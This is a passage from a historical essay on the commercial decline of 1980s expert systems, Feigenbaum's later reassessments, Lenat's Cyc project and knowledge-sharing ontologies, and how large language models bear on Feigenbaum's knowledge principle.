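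Hardware and corporate computing departments were further obstacles. Fritz Kunze, who founded the Lisp company Franz, told another session of the Computer History Museum meeting that Lisp machines, at about $100,000 each, had priced the vendors' software out of the market. Cheaper machines didn't help if the computing department refused to have Lisp on them. Feigenbaum recalled that IntelliCorp had customers in Shell's research group and tried to sell to the department that ran Shell's main computers. The manager there thought installing Lisp was crazy. He had good reason to be careful, because a failure on those machines could cost Shell a fortune and he could lose his job.

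Sales in 1989 partly support this explanation. Cutter Information Corp. found that tools for ordinary mainframes sold very well that year. Aion, a mainframe vendor, sold more medium-priced tools than any other vendor because customers wanted a personal-computer version that matched the one on their mainframe. The newsletter expected 1991 and 1992 to be better still. But by 2018 Harmon knew that the vendors of mainframe and personal-computer tools had faded at about the same time as the rest, and Lisp and its hardware cannot explain their decline.

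Feigenbaum put part of the blame on management. He said AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives, and the one he chose in a hurry at Teknowledge "wrecked the company". The historian Thomas Haigh objected that the database industry also had academic founders and bad managers, including a company head who went to prison, yet somebody was bound to get rich from it. Poor management is a weak explanation for the failure of nearly all the AI companies, even if it can account for particular cases.

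Harmon thought there had never been enough demand for expert systems. The idea that every company should run several of them had not worked out, and thirty years later companies still weren't asking for them. Lenat and Peter Friedland, formerly of IntelliCorp, rejected this view. Most people in the discussion had built or sold the technology, so they had reason to prefer a different explanation, whereas Harmon had made his living watching the market. His view is also compatible with Gill's results, since a company can have one very profitable system and no use for a second.

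Part of the demand went to ordinary software. Feigenbaum remembered a tutorial in the mid-1980s at which staff from the database company Oracle decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could put rules into their own product and did not need the expert-system companies. He said in 2018 that rule-based programming was still very much in use inside other systems. According to Harmon, several of the old vendors later sold their inference engines for "business rules", mostly to banks and government agencies that wanted to turn their procedures into rules a computer could enforce. The bank Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules. These customers did not need to interview experts, because the procedures were already in their manuals. Chang and colleagues had advised companies in 1983 to consider expert systems only where the knowledge already existed in writing.

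## The 1992 retrospective and the revised outlook

Feigenbaum publicly assessed the field while its vendors were still shrinking. In mid-December 1991 he gave the keynote speech at the first World Congress on Expert Systems in Orlando, Florida. The organisers had named a new medal after him and made him its first recipient, according to Stanford University News Service's *Feigenbaum first recipient of World Expert Systems Congress medal*. In April 1992 he published his acceptance speech as a laboratory report, *A personal View of Expert Systems* (Feigenbaum, 1992), with the same subtitle as his German talk of 1980.

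Going through his papers with a Stanford archivist in about 2005, Feigenbaum called the report one of his first "deeply autobiographical" retrospectives. He said it covered his group's work, the AI research that came before it and where he thought the field was going. He did not say whether he had already lowered his expectations when he wrote it. His notes for a 1992 speech in Singapore suggest that he was still content. He headed them "AI: Promise Fulfilled" and began with what Newell, Simon and other early AI researchers had expected. A heading is weak evidence, but his clearest statement of disappointment dates from 1993.

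### The tiger in the cage

In July 1993 Feigenbaum gave his talk "Tiger in a Cage" at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the abstract, he praised expert systems as warmly as he had in 1988, writing that they sped up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred and often reduced errors to zero. But he described industry's response as "cautious, slow, and 'linear'" rather than exponential. He compared the technology to a caged tiger and wrote that nobody yet understood what was holding it back.

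Feigenbaum told the archivist he had hoped and expected that expert systems would take over the world as spreadsheets had, but they had done so only "to some extent".

Linear and exponential growth can look the same at first, but the difference becomes large over time. IBM had 50 expert systems when Herbert Schorr forecast that the number would double every year. A company that started with 50 would have 1,600 after five years of doubling, but 300 if it added 50 a year. After one year it would have 100 either way, so early in the boom nobody could have told the two patterns apart.

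The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is enough to produce linear growth. If a team can interview experts and write rules for two systems a year, fifty teams add a hundred systems a year, however many are already running. Growth speeds up only if there are more teams or each system makes the next easier to build. Spreadsheets had no such limit, because buyers already knew what to put in them. An accountant could type in her own figures and formulas and have a result the same afternoon.

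Feigenbaum suggested that the technology might have basic flaws that did not show in the best systems, or that companies might face some difficulty in adopting knowledge systems that they did not face with other software. His evidence could not show whether such flaws existed because, like the cases in his 1988 book, it came from successes. He described himself to the archivist as "the collector of the great stories" about expert systems. One story in the file for the talk is about Trilogy, a company that grew very large. Stanford undergraduates had founded it to sell software that configured complicated products, much as XCON had done for DEC's computers.

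Ted Senator, an AI researcher who worked on the applications of the period, suggests in *Implications for AI Research* (2026) that expert systems were also limited because they often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time. If it takes 10 per cent, a program that makes diagnosis a hundred times faster frees 9.9 per cent of the working week, and one that makes it a thousand times faster frees 9.99 per cent. Feigenbaum's speed-ups could therefore be accurate and still make little difference to most of the people he expected to buy the systems.

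By 1993 Feigenbaum had revised his view of how fast expert systems would spread, but he still believed the knowledge principle explained what made them work. The remedy he favoured was more knowledge. From the late 1980s he gave talks on "LMKB", some kind of large knowledge base, though by 2005 he had forgotten what the "M" stood for. In 1993 he was speaking of "very large knowledge bases".

### A million pieces of common sense

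Feigenbaum made his fullest case for such knowledge bases in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), written with Douglas Lenat. Lenat had left Stanford for MCC, a research consortium in Texas, where in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down the common knowledge that people assume everyone else has. In the paper, he and Feigenbaum used Cyc to set out a research plan for the next thirty years.

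Lenat and Feigenbaum began with evidence for the knowledge principle. In one example, DENDRAL had to find the structure of a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. Geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. The rules for how many bonds each atom can form cut the number to 14,715,814, rules for reading the mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry cut it to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), another laboratory measurement, then left a single structure. Lenat and Feigenbaum credited the knowledge for this result, and remarked that with one candidate left, it hardly matters how cleverly a program searches. But the last step, proportionally the largest, also needed the NMR readings, and without them more than a million candidates would have remained.

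They also explained why small expert systems had done so well. In many useful fields, they wrote, a program needs only 50 to 1,000 rules to match a competent practitioner, and about the same number again to get most of the way to full expertise. After that, each new rule covers a rarer case and adds less. On this account, improving an expert system that already covers its field well requires knowledge from outside the field.

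A program needs outside knowledge when it encounters something its builders did not expect. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A factory scheduling program might have a record of a milling machine and who can operate it, but if somebody drills a hole through the machine's base plate, the program cannot work out that large parts are still safe to mill but small ones may fall through. A person in that position falls back on more general knowledge or looks for an analogy. Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis was that intelligent programs need the same resources, though they admitted that it had less evidence behind it than the knowledge principle.

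### The estimate and the plan

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that under a million frames of general knowledge would be enough, a frame being a structured record of what is known about one concept. They cited three estimates of about that size. The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that people store four new items an hour in long-term memory until adulthood, which over 200,000 hours gives 800,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two figures are products of rough guesses. Minsky's method would give eight million if people stored 40 items an hour.

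They expected the work to take about ten years, 200 person-years and $50 million. Each person would therefore have to write 5,000 frames a year, or about 20 every working day, whereas the MYCIN team wrote about a hundred rules a year. A frame about umbrellas is easier to write than a rule about meningitis because the writer already knows the subject, but the plan still depended on common sense taking far less work to capture than expertise.

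Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that a program could not acquire its first large knowledge base by learning. Lenat had written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that discovered new concepts and then ran out of interesting ones. He and Feigenbaum blamed the small amount of knowledge the programs had started with. A program with little knowledge learns slowly, so people would have to write the first large knowledge base by hand. Once it was big enough, the program could learn faster by reading, and after catching up with human knowledge it would learn by making its own discoveries. They thought three decades would be enough, which put the end of the plan in about 2017.

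Cyc tested the plan for longer than its inventors had intended. It became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994, and Lenat ran it until his death in 2023. By 2017 Cyc contained roughly 1.5 million concepts and 25 million statements, and its staff had spent more than 1,000 person-years on it, at least five times the estimate. Cycorp sold it for specialised work, such as helping medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records. If a concept is roughly equivalent to a frame, the original guess about size was not far off, but the prediction of what would happen at that size was wrong. Reading never took over from hand-coding, and Cyc did not become the common foundation for other people's programs. A defender could say that it needed ten times as much knowledge, but that would abandon the figure that Lenat and Feigenbaum had named and proposed to test by building the system.

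### Shared knowledge and the library of the future

Other researchers hoped to spread the work of building knowledge bases across many systems by reusing knowledge already written down. In *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing*, Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) described a programme funded by the US Air Force's research office, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and a non-profit research corporation. Feigenbaum was not an author, but Senator was, and so was Thomas Gruber, who worked in Feigenbaum's laboratory. The group complained that builders had to start a new knowledge base from scratch for almost every system, even within a single field such as medicine. They hoped future builders would assemble most of a system from existing parts and write only the knowledge specific to the job.

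One obstacle was that knowledge bases used many different languages. The programme's solution was an intermediate language that every other language could be translated to and from. With ten languages, direct translation requires 90 programs, one for each ordered pair, while translation through an intermediate language requires 20, two for each language.

Translation does not help if two knowledge bases divide up the world differently. Neches and colleagues gave the example of one that divides objects into physical and abstract, and another that divides them into those that can be taken apart, those that cannot, those that are conscious and those that are not. They proposed dealing with such mismatches through shared ontologies, which explicitly define the terms in a field and how they may be combined. Several groups working with Stanford had already found that they were describing mechanical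 devices with much the same concepts under slightly different names.

Ontologies lasted better than the rest of the programme. The World Wide Web Consortium issued a language for them, OWL, in 2004, and biologists use a very large one, the Gene Ontology, to describe what genes do. But few builders assembled expert systems from a library of parts. Heckerman's objection to certainty factors suggests one reason. Two groups can agree on what "fever" means and still need different strengths for a rule that infers an infection from it.

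Feigenbaum himself expected all this to lead to a "library of the future", which he described in a lecture at Aston University in Birmingham in November 1986. He published a version in the journal *Long Range Planning* in 1989 and continued to annotate his copy afterwards. The library would be what he called a knowledge server. While a conventional library or file server finds documents for people to read and interpret, a knowledge server would hold knowledge in a form it could reason with. People would ask it questions in ordinary language, and it would collect and summarise relevant information, advise them on particular problems, justify its advice, and criticise their hypotheses.

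This forecast described what people would one day do with computers more accurately than any other he made in these years. Chatbots now do all of it, though not always reliably. But he was wrong about how such a machine would work. He expected it to draw on carefully structured knowledge bases, whereas chatbots draw on language models that learn from ordinary text.

Feigenbaum later came closer to that method. In 2002 DARPA asked senior researchers for ideas for a new AI programme, and he discussed possible grand challenges with Raj Reddy, his co-winner of the 1994 Turing Award, and Ramanathan Guha, formerly of Cyc. In a 2003 *Journal of the ACM* article, Feigenbaum proposed that one program should build a large knowledge base by reading text, cutting the effort of knowledge engineering tenfold, and that another should distil a huge one from the web. He still wanted a knowledge base, but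 people would no longer have to write most of it.

### Language models and the knowledge principle

A large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, and stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights. Senator regards these models as another way to capture knowledge. They learn it from what people have put on the internet, whereas the builders of expert systems coded it by hand. This knowledge is extensive and easy to use, but nobody has checked it all, and people can hardly inspect it.

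On a reading favourable to Feigenbaum, the knowledge principle would predict this. Programs of much the same design can answer questions about law, chemistry or cookery, depending on the text they are trained on, and can do nothing useful before training. EMYCIN depended on its rules in the same way. The commercial history also fits, since buyers in the 1980s wanted more than empty shells, and a language model comes with the knowledge included. *Edward Feigenbaum*, an unsigned profile in You On AI Field Guide, sums up this view by calling his premise confirmed and his method bypassed.

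The opposing case starts with the other claims Lenat and Feigenbaum built into the principle in 1987. They held that much of a program's knowledge had to be explicit, so that other parts of the program could examine and correct it. A microbiologist could find MYCIN's streptococcus rule and dispute it, but no single place in a language model corresponds to that rule. They also listed things that impatient researchers wished were true, including "If only our neural net were big enough." Language models are very big neural nets, and they easily handle sentences that Lenat and Feigenbaum used to show the need for a hand-built store of common sense. One such sentence is about seeing the Statue of Liberty while flying over New York, and the reader has to know that statues don't fly to understand it.

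Lenat and Feigenbaum's warning about learning from nothing was half right. A language model starts from random weights and learns slowly, needing trillions of words where a child needs some tens of millions. But they did not foresee that so much text would be available in digital form, or that computers would become cheap enough to process it. They had also described common sense as something people rarely pass on explicitly, but programs later learned a great deal of it from text whose writers had not stated it.

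In 2019 Richard Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, argued more generally that building human knowledge into programs helps at first but later holds them back, and that general methods that use growing computer power eventually do better. This contradicts Feigenbaum's advice on how to build AI, but not quite his claim that a finished program's competence comes from its knowledge, since Sutton's general methods work largely by acquiring knowledge.

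Better reasoning helps even when the stored knowledge stays the same. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, solved more mathematics problems when it had longer to work on each, with no change in its weights. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted strategies for reasoning as knowledge, so they could reply that a model that has learned when to check a calculation or abandon an approach simply knows more. But if everything a program learns counts as knowledge, the principle cannot be wrong, and it no longer helps a builder choose between adding facts and allowing more thinking time. The version Feigenbaum took from DENDRAL and MYCIN did favor adding knowledge, but that advice is now doubtful for difficult problems.

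Feigenbaum has continued to speak about the field. The programme for AAAI's January 2026 conference in Singapore lists a lecture for his 90th birthday on the past, present and future of AI, for which he promised "Highlights (and Advice)" from seventy years (AAAI, 2025).
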